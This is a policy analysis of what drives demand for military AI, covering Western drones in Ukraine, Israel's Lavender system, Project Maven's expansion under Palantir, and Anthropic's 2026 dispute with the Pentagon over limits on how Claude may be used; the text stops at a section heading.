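Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the drones worked poorly under Russian jamming and frustrated soldiers (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*). Anduril later sent about 100 Altius drones, which can carry explosives. Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024 because they lost their connection and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

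Anduril acknowledged that both drones had struggled but replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at the start, Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. At the time, jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. The company said its engineers had worked alongside Ukrainian units and redesigned the Ghost using their feedback. Britain later arranged a £30 million purchase of Altius drones for the Ukrainian navy, and the British defense ministry said the navy was satisfied with them. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment on how Anduril's equipment performed.

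The German government funded Helsing's drones. About 40 percent of the HF-1 strike drones shipped to Ukraine were still in storage, according to a November 2025 German defense ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw and Kyiv Post summarized. Only 25 percent of the newer HX-2 drones could launch in front-line tests. The HX-2 also lacked some of the AI features the company had promised, according to Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026). Militarnyi's *WELT*, an account of another German investigation, gives the drone's hit rate as 35.7 percent.

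Helsing (2026) called the Bloomberg report misleading. The company said that more than six units had asked to order the HX-2, and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. It also cited hit rates at or close to 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, though those tests presumably didn't include jamming like Russia's. Helsing later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment of their wartime performance (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026).

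The DW reporter joined a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk. The HX-2 failed to start, took off on a second attempt and then abandoned its mission because of clouds. On the next mission it hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said that the HF-1 had also started badly but had improved after soldiers complained, and now hit more than half its targets in that area. The sergeant wanted to keep using the HX-2, but admitted that it sometimes had trouble connecting to its ground station. The soldiers had found other shortcomings that they did not want to make public. The sergeant's account is the most convincing evidence in Helsing's favor because it comes from a user who acknowledged problems with both drones. But Germany pays for the drones, so neither the sergeant nor the units that asked for more had to give up anything else to get them.

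The same problem affects most evidence from Western drones in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government accepts American drones as gifts but has shown little interest in buying them, because Ukrainian ones cost far less, according to *'Battle-tested in Ukraine'*, a late-2024 article in the Kyiv Independent. James Acuna, a former CIA officer who advises on drones, told the newspaper that American companies were in Ukraine mainly to win Pentagon contracts. Some bought a three-day package that included a hotel and a unit to evaluate the drone on test ranges far from the fighting. None of five Ukrainian drone pilots and builders the newspaper spoke to had seen an Anduril product at the front.

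Rejection by Ukrainian users did Anduril little visible harm at home. Its valuation rose from $8.5 billion in December 2023 to $14 billion the following August. The Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the same day that one nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground in an Air Force test in Florida. One crash doesn't show that a drone is useless, and the purchase was partly for testing. Still, the label "battle-tested in Ukraine" can help sell a drone to officials who can't easily find out what the soldiers thought of it. In that case, suppliers use a war that creates demand from the forces in one country to promote their products in another.

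The Hornet is the main exception. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, grew out of a venture that Schmidt founded, and Schmidt, one of the richest people in Silicon Valley, is the kind of supplier the supplier-push argument describes. Yet Ukraine uses thousands of Hornets a month. Under a 2025 agreement with Swift Beat, another name for Schmidt's operation, Ukraine was to receive the company's drones at cost, according to UNITED24 Media. A venture fund that needs enormous returns could not sell at cost for long. Schmidt may hope to earn the money elsewhere, as Marines launched a Hornet at an exercise in California in July 2026. But whatever the supplier's motives, the drone met a need Ukrainian forces already had.

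### Israel built its own

Israel's army developed its best-known targeting software itself. Unit 8200, a large military intelligence unit, built Lavender, which estimates how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to an armed group. The army also uses the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike. No company sold Lavender to the army, so limits on lobbying or venture capital would not have prevented its development.

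The Israeli case comes closer to technology push and demand from leaders than to operator pull. In 2021, the commander of Unit 8200 published a book under his initials, arguing that people were a bottleneck in finding targets and that machines should remove it. The Guardian identified him in 2024 as Yossi Sariel. He was a senior officer with a technical idea and a unit full of programmers. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the armed forces, boasted in 2023 that the army had once found 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine now produced 100 in a day.

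Israeli intelligence officers used the Lavender software, but they didn't necessarily ask for what it gave them. Yuval Abraham interviewed six of them for +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said commanders kept demanding more targets after the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army disputed this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

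Companies supplied much of the computing power behind the Israeli military's software. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its defense ministry. Google has said that the contract does not cover sensitive military work related to weapons or intelligence. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the October 7, 2023 attack. The companies had been selling these services for years, so the war is the obvious explanation for the jump. Without the companies, the army would still have had its targeting software, but it might have processed much less data.

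### Does pull favor accuracy or volume?

Ukrainian drone pilots want accurate drones, meaning ones that reach the spot they have marked, because each miss wastes a drone and gives the target time to escape. This accuracy can also protect people nearby, since a unit that needs two drones instead of nine to hit a target sends fewer stray explosives into a village.

Choosing the right target is a different kind of accuracy, and users have less reason to pay for it unless they would suffer from a mistake. Near the front line, a drone that misidentifies its target might attack its own side. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian organization that trains drone pilots, told Euromaidan Press that soldiers generally avoided AI targeting there, and that it worked best on fixed targets 40 to 120 kilometers away, where friendly fire was less likely. A drone commander added that AI can mistake a puddle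 with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. Soldiers do show restraint when a mistake could hit their own side, but civilians far behind the enemy's lines have no such influence over what a brigade orders.

Ukraine's points system mostly rewards results. The examples Brave1's director gave Petrov all add points for something a unit has done, and none deducts points for hitting the wrong target. Brave1 checks video of each strike, so a unit probably earns nothing for an obvious mistake, but missing out on 12 points is a small penalty. Some Ukrainians also worry that the leaderboard turns killing into a game.

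CSIS reports that people still decide whether to attack and can override the drone. Terminal guidance weakens their ability to override it, because it is meant to let a drone finish an attack after the link to the pilot has failed. If a child runs into the road at that point, the pilot can't call the drone back. A fiber-optic cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but soldiers chose it because it worked, and they will presumably give it up where AI works better.

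In Israel, commanders were asking for more targets. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said checks on Lavender's suggestions often lasted about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They knew from a sample that the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Longer checks would have caught some of these errors but produced fewer targets.

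## Demand from Pentagon leaders and the growth of Project Maven

The best-known American targeting system, like Israel's, began with an idea from near the top of the military. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven by ordering a small team to apply AI to drone video. The project later produced the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that American commanders used to pick targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Soldiers and companies also did a great deal to shape the project, so its history helps show who drove demand at each point.

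### When the order comes first

When demand comes from leaders, a deputy secretary can order an office to buy something that no user has requested, whereas a company has to persuade someone to buy its product. The deputy secretary also won't have to work with what the office buys, as a soldier would.

Leaders can have good reasons to act without a request from users. An Army brigade probably wouldn't spend its own money to store its data in a form that Air Force planners can read, because it would gain little, even if a commander in charge of both would gain a lot. But leaders can use the same argument to defend a system that users dislike. Army headquarters used it to defend DCGS-A while soldiers were asking for Palantir, and the Pentagon now uses it in Palantir's favor.

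It can also be unclear where the demand behind an order came from, because a leader might be approving something that soldiers have wanted for years or that a company proposed last week. Comparing the date of the order with the dates of the users' first recorded request and the supplier's first proposal helps identify the source. If users asked first, the order only sped up operator pull. If a company proposed the product first and no user had asked for it, the leader was probably approving supplier push. Demand from leaders is clearest when the order came before both the request and the proposal.

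### Drone video, Google and Palantir

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the military never had enough analysts to watch all its drone video. Some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Cameron Stanley, who now runs the Pentagon's AI office, said that people who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*). Stanley led Project Maven only from late 2021, so this isn't a firsthand account of 2017, but he describes a specific problem, and hours of unwatched video are easy to count.

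The analysts needed help, but that doesn't mean they asked for AI. The Pentagon could have trained more analysts or flown fewer drones. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work chose software after about five years of rapid improvement in image recognition, so advances in the technology also contributed to his order.

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir stepped in shortly afterward. Because the project continued without Google, the demand for it can't have depended on Google. But Google's withdrawal doesn't show what would have happened if every capable company had refused.

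Maven's product also changed after Palantir arrived. The original task was to find objects in video. The Maven Smart System combines video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. It ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit a target and lets the user order the strike. Combining data was already Palantir's business, so the product may have grown toward what the supplier sold.

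But users had their own reasons to want this. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, recalled that people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Stanley said they had moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Both men helped build Maven, so they have an interest in making the old way look bad, but soldiers in Afghanistan had complained about much the same thing in 2011. Palantir's interest in sales and the users' need favored the same result, and only early design documents could show which one the developers were following.

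### Trials with the 18th Airborne Corps

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried the software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers were still adding features in 2024, so soldiers could use the system and find its faults before the Pentagon bought it in quantity. This kind of trial is much closer than a written requirement to what the Army's 1974 review recommended.

It is also the best case for operator pull in Maven's history. But a corps is a large organization under a three-star general, and its members may not all want the same thing. If the general likes the system, that counts as operator pull because commanders use it too, but an analyst several levels below might experience the general's enthusiasm as an order.

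Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Maven grew because people liked it. She also said that the system had succeeded because it had "very little structure," and that it would have grown less if the Pentagon had made it a program of record earlier (DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*). If that is right, much of Maven's early growth happened without an order from senior leaders.

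However, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licenses, so a command gave up little by adopting Maven, unlike a Ukrainian unit that spends its points on a drone. The early growth shows that many people found the software useful enough to learn, but not that their commands would have paid for it.

### The money grows faster than the number of users

In May 2024, the Pentagon's AI office gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, which moved Maven from prototype to production. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands.

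A year later, the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and officials said they were anticipating future demand. They may simply have based a good forecast on the number of people signing up. But a leader who pays for licenses in advance also makes the forecast more likely to come true, because the software is then available and someone has a reason to get people to use it.

The Marine Corps arranged its own license several months later. In *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025), the U.S. Marine Corps announced that the license would give "all Marines" access. But Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that until October 2026 it covered only certain commands on one secret network. The announcement of a license is therefore poor evidence of how many people can use a product, and even weaker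 evidence of how many do use it.

The largest increase came in the budget request for fiscal year 2027. Maven's licenses come out of a budget program called Mission Command Applications, which also pays for engineering and cloud computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) gives the planned amounts:

| Fiscal year | Planned or requested |
|---|---|
| 2025 | More than $103 million |
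| 2026 | More than $240 million |
| 2027 | More than $2 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 | More than $1.9 billion a year |

The 2027 request includes more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. Over five years, the program would cost at least $9.6 billion, about seven times the contract ceiling that officials set in 2025. (CSIS gives $2.3 billion for 2027, but that figure also covers a related system called the Joint Fires Network.)

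Planned spending on Maven has grown much faster than its number of users. Maven had just over 20,000 users in May 2025 and just over 100,000 in September 2026. The 2025 plan came to about $5,000 per user at the first count, and the 2027 request comes to about $20,000 per user at the second. The comparison is rough, because other offices paid for some of the earlier work and the request is partly for people who don't have the software yet. Still, leaders have committed to expanding Maven far beyond what its existing users needed to keep working.

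The request also suggests which users the leaders had in mind. Most of the new money supports an effort to build "AI-enabled headquarters." Another $60 million, only about 4 percent of the amount for expanding Maven itself, is for a browser-based version for people near the front with poor connections.

### The memo of March 9, 2026

Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg's four-page order to make Maven a program of record contained almost two dozen instructions. Feinberg wanted the AI office to take over the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had run part of it since 2022. He also directed the department to move all Maven contracts onto the large agreement the Army had signed with Palantir in 2025.

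The order had a practical justification. Probasco explained that the services don't start organizing training and maintenance for a system until it is a program of record, so Maven had many users and no formal training. But Probasco thought leaders could have told the services to organize both without changing Maven's status, and feared that the change might "squash the innovation" that had made the system popular. Probasco also supposed that Palantir had wanted the change because it would be good for business.

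Feinberg's other reason was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), a plan under which the Pentagon hopes to connect every service's sensors, weapons and commanders. Only leaders are likely to have this kind of need. It is also so broad that almost any software that shares data could be said to serve it, which makes it close to the unlimited wants that Mowery and Rosenberg warned about. In April 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and wasn't tracking progress toward concrete goals.

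DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the change would disrupt their work. Northern Command called it a positive step, and Transportation Command, which described Maven as one of several tools it used, had no concerns. The others declined to comment on the change, referred questions to the Pentagon or gave a general statement. These responses are little evidence of whether the commands supported or opposed the change, since few officers would criticize a deputy secretary's order to a reporter.

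A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the military could be locked in to Palantir for a decade if Maven became the single platform for command and control. Who owns Maven would then matter a great deal. Terrill describes it as government-owned software that Palantir developed, but Stanley called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product," and the budget pays for licenses. The second description is more likely to be right because Stanley's office runs the system. If it is, the Pentagon couldn't simply hand Maven to another company. The budget does provide money for other companies to build applications, but they would have to build them on Palantir's platform.

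### Did the transition happen?

Feinberg's deadline was the end of September 2026. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that it met it.

In early August, an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The new director was Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. By late November she had left the post, according to an anonymous source quoted in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. The AI office had meanwhile become the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence." The office had also removed most of its officials' names from its website.

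Congress hadn't provided the money either. On November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate's defense spending bill was still a draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). Maven had a leader's order, a budget line and a request for $2 billion, but no appropriation yet.

In *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (October 2022), Demarest reported an official's complaint that legislators had held up an earlier move of Maven. NGA took over part of the project anyway, and Palantir says this part became a program of record in 2023. That program was separate from the Maven Smart System, so accounts may say either that Maven became a program of record in 2023 or that Feinberg made it one in 2026.

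### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. An assessment quoted by CSIS concluded that this cell could match the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

The comparison shows that a certain output took a hundred times fewer people, but it doesn't isolate Maven's contribution, because computers, networks and sensors also improved a great deal in the twenty years between the two cells. The 20 people also depended on others outside the cell, such as the engineers who kept the software running and the people who trained its image recognition. And the 2003 cell was fighting a war, whereas the corps was in an exercise. If these differences accounted for nine-tenths of the improvement, Maven would still have let one person do the work of ten, so the system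 is probably very useful.

### Thirteen thousand targets

Officials have released several figures on the war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS says this is ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. Terrill reports more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. According to Harper, Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

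These numbers suggest that the first day was unusual. If forces hit 1,000 targets that day and 2,000 in four days, they averaged about 330 a day on the second, third and fourth. The average over 38 days was about 340. Planners usually prepare a list of targets before a war starts, so the first day's total probably reflects months of planning and the number of aircraft and missiles ready more than how fast Maven could find new targets. The later rate is a better guide to what the military could sustain with the system, though it also depended on the supply of bombs.

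None of these figures is about accuracy. A wrong target counts as much as a right one, and the officials who gave the totals did not give an error rate. The number of mistakes is simply

wrong targets = targets struck × error rate

so each percentage point of error in 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong ones. If a system lets a military strike ten times as many targets, the error rate has to fall by nine-tenths just to keep the number of mistakes the same.

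CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. If an analyst used to handle ten targets an hour, or one every six minutes, a tenfold increase would leave 36 seconds for each, not far from the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described. That could still be an improvement. If Cukor was right that only 3 percent of the time used to go to analysis, the analyst was spending about 11 seconds of those six minutes on judgment. With the data already on the screen, most of the 36 seconds could go to judgment.

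Accuracy depends on whether leaders use the time Maven saves to check targets or to strike more of them, and the figures they choose to publish are all about striking more. An NGA official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, that language models make targeting another five times faster. If that multiplied the first increase, the analyst would have about seven seconds per target, which is less than before even on Cukor's figures.

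### A hundred thousand users

The user numbers come partly from Palantir, which claims that they doubled every six months for more than two years. Pentagon officials' figures support roughly that rate for the period from May 2025 to January 2026, when Maven grew from just over 20,000 users to about 50,000.

James Mazol, a senior research official, credited the war with Iran for the rise from 50,000 users to more than 100,000 in the eight months to September. But if the earlier trend had continued, the number would have reached about 125,000 in that time without a war. The figures are too round to show that growth slowed, though they make it hard to argue that the war created the demand. The contracts of 2024 and 2025 also came before the war.

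A user could be an officer who plans strikes on the system every day or one who logged in once for a class. The Marine Corps gives a somewhat better figure. About 5,500 Marines, or around 3 percent of the active-duty force, used Maven in a single month in the summer of 2026. Maven is available to all Marines, so most of those who could have used it that month didn't. That isn't a bad sign in itself, since most Marines don't work in a headquarters.

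It has also become harder to tell whether people use Maven by choice. In June 2026 the Marine Corps replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so Marines now have to use Maven to file them. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). It now supports logistics and budgeting too (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Combining systems may well save everyone time, but once the alternatives are gone, continued use of Maven is no longer evidence that people prefer it.

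Mazol said that "everybody wants this" once they see what Maven can do, and in the same remarks said that the Pentagon was spreading it to all the commands. Both could be true. Harper (2026) reports in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven. This is some independent evidence of demand, because the Coast Guard belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and Feinberg can't give it orders. But the Coast Guard's leaders made that decision, and its crews may not have asked for Maven.

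### Maven and the five questions

The source of demand changed as Maven grew.

| | 2017 order | Army exercises | Contracts of 2024 and 2025 | March 2026 memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the problem? | Analysts with too much video | Staffs with too many separate systems | Commands and the AI office | Leaders who wanted the services to share one system |
| Who proposed AI? | Pentagon leaders | Probably the Maven team | The AI office, after trials | Feinberg, who named the product |
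| Who wrote the specification? | The Maven team | Developers, with soldiers trying each version | Unclear, but it fit a product that already existed | Nobody had to, since the product already existed |
| Who paid before a contract? | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, on top of a platform that Palantir's investors had financed | The Pentagon, for the prototype | Does not apply |
| Who keeps using it when free to stop? | Unknown | The corps, through several exercises | A growing number of people, whose commands did not pay | Hard to tell, because Maven has replaced other systems |

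Demand from Pentagon leaders was strongest in 2017, when Work issued his order, and in 2026, when Feinberg issued his. In between, soldiers tried the software and many people chose to use it, so Feinberg had far more evidence to support his order than Work did. But that evidence came from the Maven of 2025, which had tens of thousands of users, and Feinberg was ordering something several times larger.

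### "Funding Palantir"

On August 4, 2026, Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir." The memo directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to fund more through the end of 2028 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). That eight-month sum is about what the Pentagon had planned to spend on the whole Mission Command Applications program in fiscal year 2026.

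Feinberg justified the money by writing that Palantir was helping the department and its prime contractors understand why important munitions were late. The problem is real, and the Senate Appropriations Committee independently complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the operations of 2026 revealed how shallow American munitions stocks were. But a missile shortage doesn't determine which company the department should hire. Feinberg nevertheless started with the supplier and the amount, without specifying the products or which budget would pay for them.

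An unnamed official defended the memo, telling Vincent that the department often issues such memos for many companies to speed up production. If that is true, the memo is little evidence of Palantir's influence. The official could easily have shown this with one similar memo about another company, but declined to give an example.

The official also connected the memo to the Business Operators for National Defense (BOND) program, as did two of Vincent's anonymous sources. The Pentagon launched BOND in February 2026 to place business executives inside its procurement process, where they look for bureaucratic obstacles and ways to deliver weapons sooner. The Pentagon's case for this is reasonable, since someone who has run a factory may see why a missile line is slow more quickly than an official who has only managed contracts.

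Executives may recommend what they know, or what they or their friends own. Suppliers normally have to influence officials from outside, but BOND places people from industry next to the officials who decide. Showing that a supplier caused the Palantir memo would require knowing which executives advised on it, whether any of them had an interest in the company, and what Feinberg had planned before they arrived. The Pentagon has not provided this information. Until it does, the memo can only be treated as demand from a leader, which suppliers may or may not have encouraged.

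Critics also point to personal ties. Peter Thiel, a Palantir co-founder, is a prominent conservative donor, and Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight notes that he is close to the vice president. Feinberg used to run Cerberus, a large investment firm. These ties are evidence of contact, not influence, but they are a reason to ask for the missing records. Leaders can also turn against a supplier, as they did in 2026 with Anthropic, whose language model was already part of Maven.

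### Two other orders from the top

Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy secretary of defense before Feinberg, announced in August 2023 that the Pentagon's Replicator program would field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within 18 to 24 months. She presented the program as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator was a clear case of demand from leaders because it set a quantity and a deadline before the Pentagon had announced which products it would buy.

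By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had reportedly received hundreds of drones, not thousands. The program did speed up several purchases that the services were already planning. But an order alone doesn't provide factories, trained crews or drones that work. Hicks's choices included Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X, which belong to drone families that had performed poorly for many Ukrainian users.

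The Pentagon's leaders responded with more orders. By October 2026 the Pentagon had a new drone-buying team (Vincent (2026), in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*, reports that the head of the Defense Innovation Unit had also taken leave to help steer an effort called AutoWarCom and would report directly to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth. These changes show how much leaders want drones, but they aren't evidence that units are using the ones they have.

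In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" military. It set up seven "pace-setting projects," including software agents for planning battles, a project to develop tactics for drone swarms, and GenAI.mil, the portal for office work. It also required officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release.

A great many people use GenAI.mil, so it succeeded by the standard that Replicator missed. But the portal had opened a month before the strategy, so Hegseth adopted a project already under way. It was also easy to spread, because millions of people already used chatbots at home, and trying one at work took a few minutes and cost the user nothing. A drone, by contrast, has to be built, and a unit has to store it, practice with it and trust it in combat. No comparable figures exist for the swarm project, the part of the strategy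 that most resembles Replicator.

The two orders and Maven suggest that people adopt a product fairly easily when ordered to if it already works and they have begun to want it. Both conditions were already met for Feinberg's memo and Hegseth's strategy, whereas Hicks was trying to create the supply, demand and training at the same time, in two years.

### Rivalry with China

China is the reason leaders give most often for wanting AI. Hicks cited it for Replicator, and the Senate committee listed it first among the adversaries that prompted its 2027 recommendation. This demand comes largely from leaders because no American unit has fought China since the Korean War, so none can report from experience what it would need.

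In 2014, before the boom in defense startups, Work was already promoting new technology as an answer to China and Russia. Startups promote the same threat, but the timing suggests that Pentagon leaders didn't get the idea entirely from them. Rivalry with China helps explain the size of the budget, but it explains much less about what the software does. Maven's first task was to analyze drone video from the Middle East, and its largest use so far has been against Iran.

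China's military describes its needs from the top down. Its 2019 defense white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. Chinese military newspapers have also complained for about a decade of the "five incapables," meaning that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises.

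This need differs from the one behind Maven, which arose because American analysts had too much information from the wars they were fighting. China hasn't fought a war since 1979, and its leaders worry that their officers lack judgment, so software that helps a commander decide would appeal to those leaders even if no commander had asked for it.

Chinese companies can't lobby an independent legislature or sue the army, as Palantir did in the United States, yet China's leaders want many of the same things as the Pentagon's. This suggests that rivalry and new technology can produce demand for military AI without Silicon Valley's investors. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese planners study the American military closely. If American companies helped persuade the Pentagon to want AI, Chinese leaders may have copied some of that demand. The Pentagon, in turn, now cites China's plans as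 a reason to buy more.

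## Which controls work if suppliers drive demand

A control on military AI has leverage if it changes what armed forces field or how they use it, and if the parties can't easily get around it. Suppose Congress made Larkfield, the imaginary startup, publish the name of every officer it takes to lunch. Larkfield could hardly avoid the rule, but the same software would probably reach the same brigades. If Larkfield's founders instead refused to let the Army use their software for strikes, the Army would have to change how it uses Larkfield's product, but it could buy a rival's.

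People who think that suppliers drive demand usually want to control suppliers. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Sellers create much of the demand for military AI.
2. A limit on a seller makes it offer less, or offer its product for fewer uses.
3. No other seller offers what the first one has stopped offering.
4. Armed forces therefore adopt less AI, or use it differently.

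The third premise is the weakest, even if the first is true. A company can persuade a military that it needs language models and then lose control of the demand it created, because the military now wants them from any seller. Something like this happened to Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in 2024. Anthropic's model Claude provided the Maven Smart System's language features. According to CSIS, news reports also describe Claude's use in the January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela.

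The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest history of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare." In the fall of 2025, during talks about whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

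On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by February 27, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep out suppliers an adversary might use for sabotage. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

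The Pentagon already had replacements. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had agreed on February 23 to supply its model for classified systems, and OpenAI reached an agreement on February 27. Google followed in late April. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

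One company's refusal rarely removes a product from the market. Suppose five companies could supply a model, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the military would still find a seller about two times out of three. In practice, the decisions aren't independent. One refusal may encourage employees at other companies to demand the same, but it also leaves more money for any company that agrees.

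### Both sides' reasons

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular military operation, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

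The Pentagon held that the law and the military should determine how to use a weapon, and that no company should have a veto. Emil Michael, its research chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) similarly argues that a vendor with control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product.

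The worry about dependence is reasonable, because an officer planning an attack needs to know that the software will work the next morning. But the court found that Anthropic had no way to access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it. The government then shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. That is possible, though the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it.

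### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority when he barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

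On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government had already told the judges that Lin's ruling concerned a separate action under a different statute, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

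Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, so the appeals ruling stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

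Neither a win nor a loss for Anthropic in court would force the Pentagon to accept a company's limits. Lin wrote that the department is "free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges in May that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). But a win would let other companies refuse terms with less fear of punishment, while a loss would make refusing look much riskier and make it even easier for the Pentagon to find another supplier that accepts its terms.

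### What the other companies accepted

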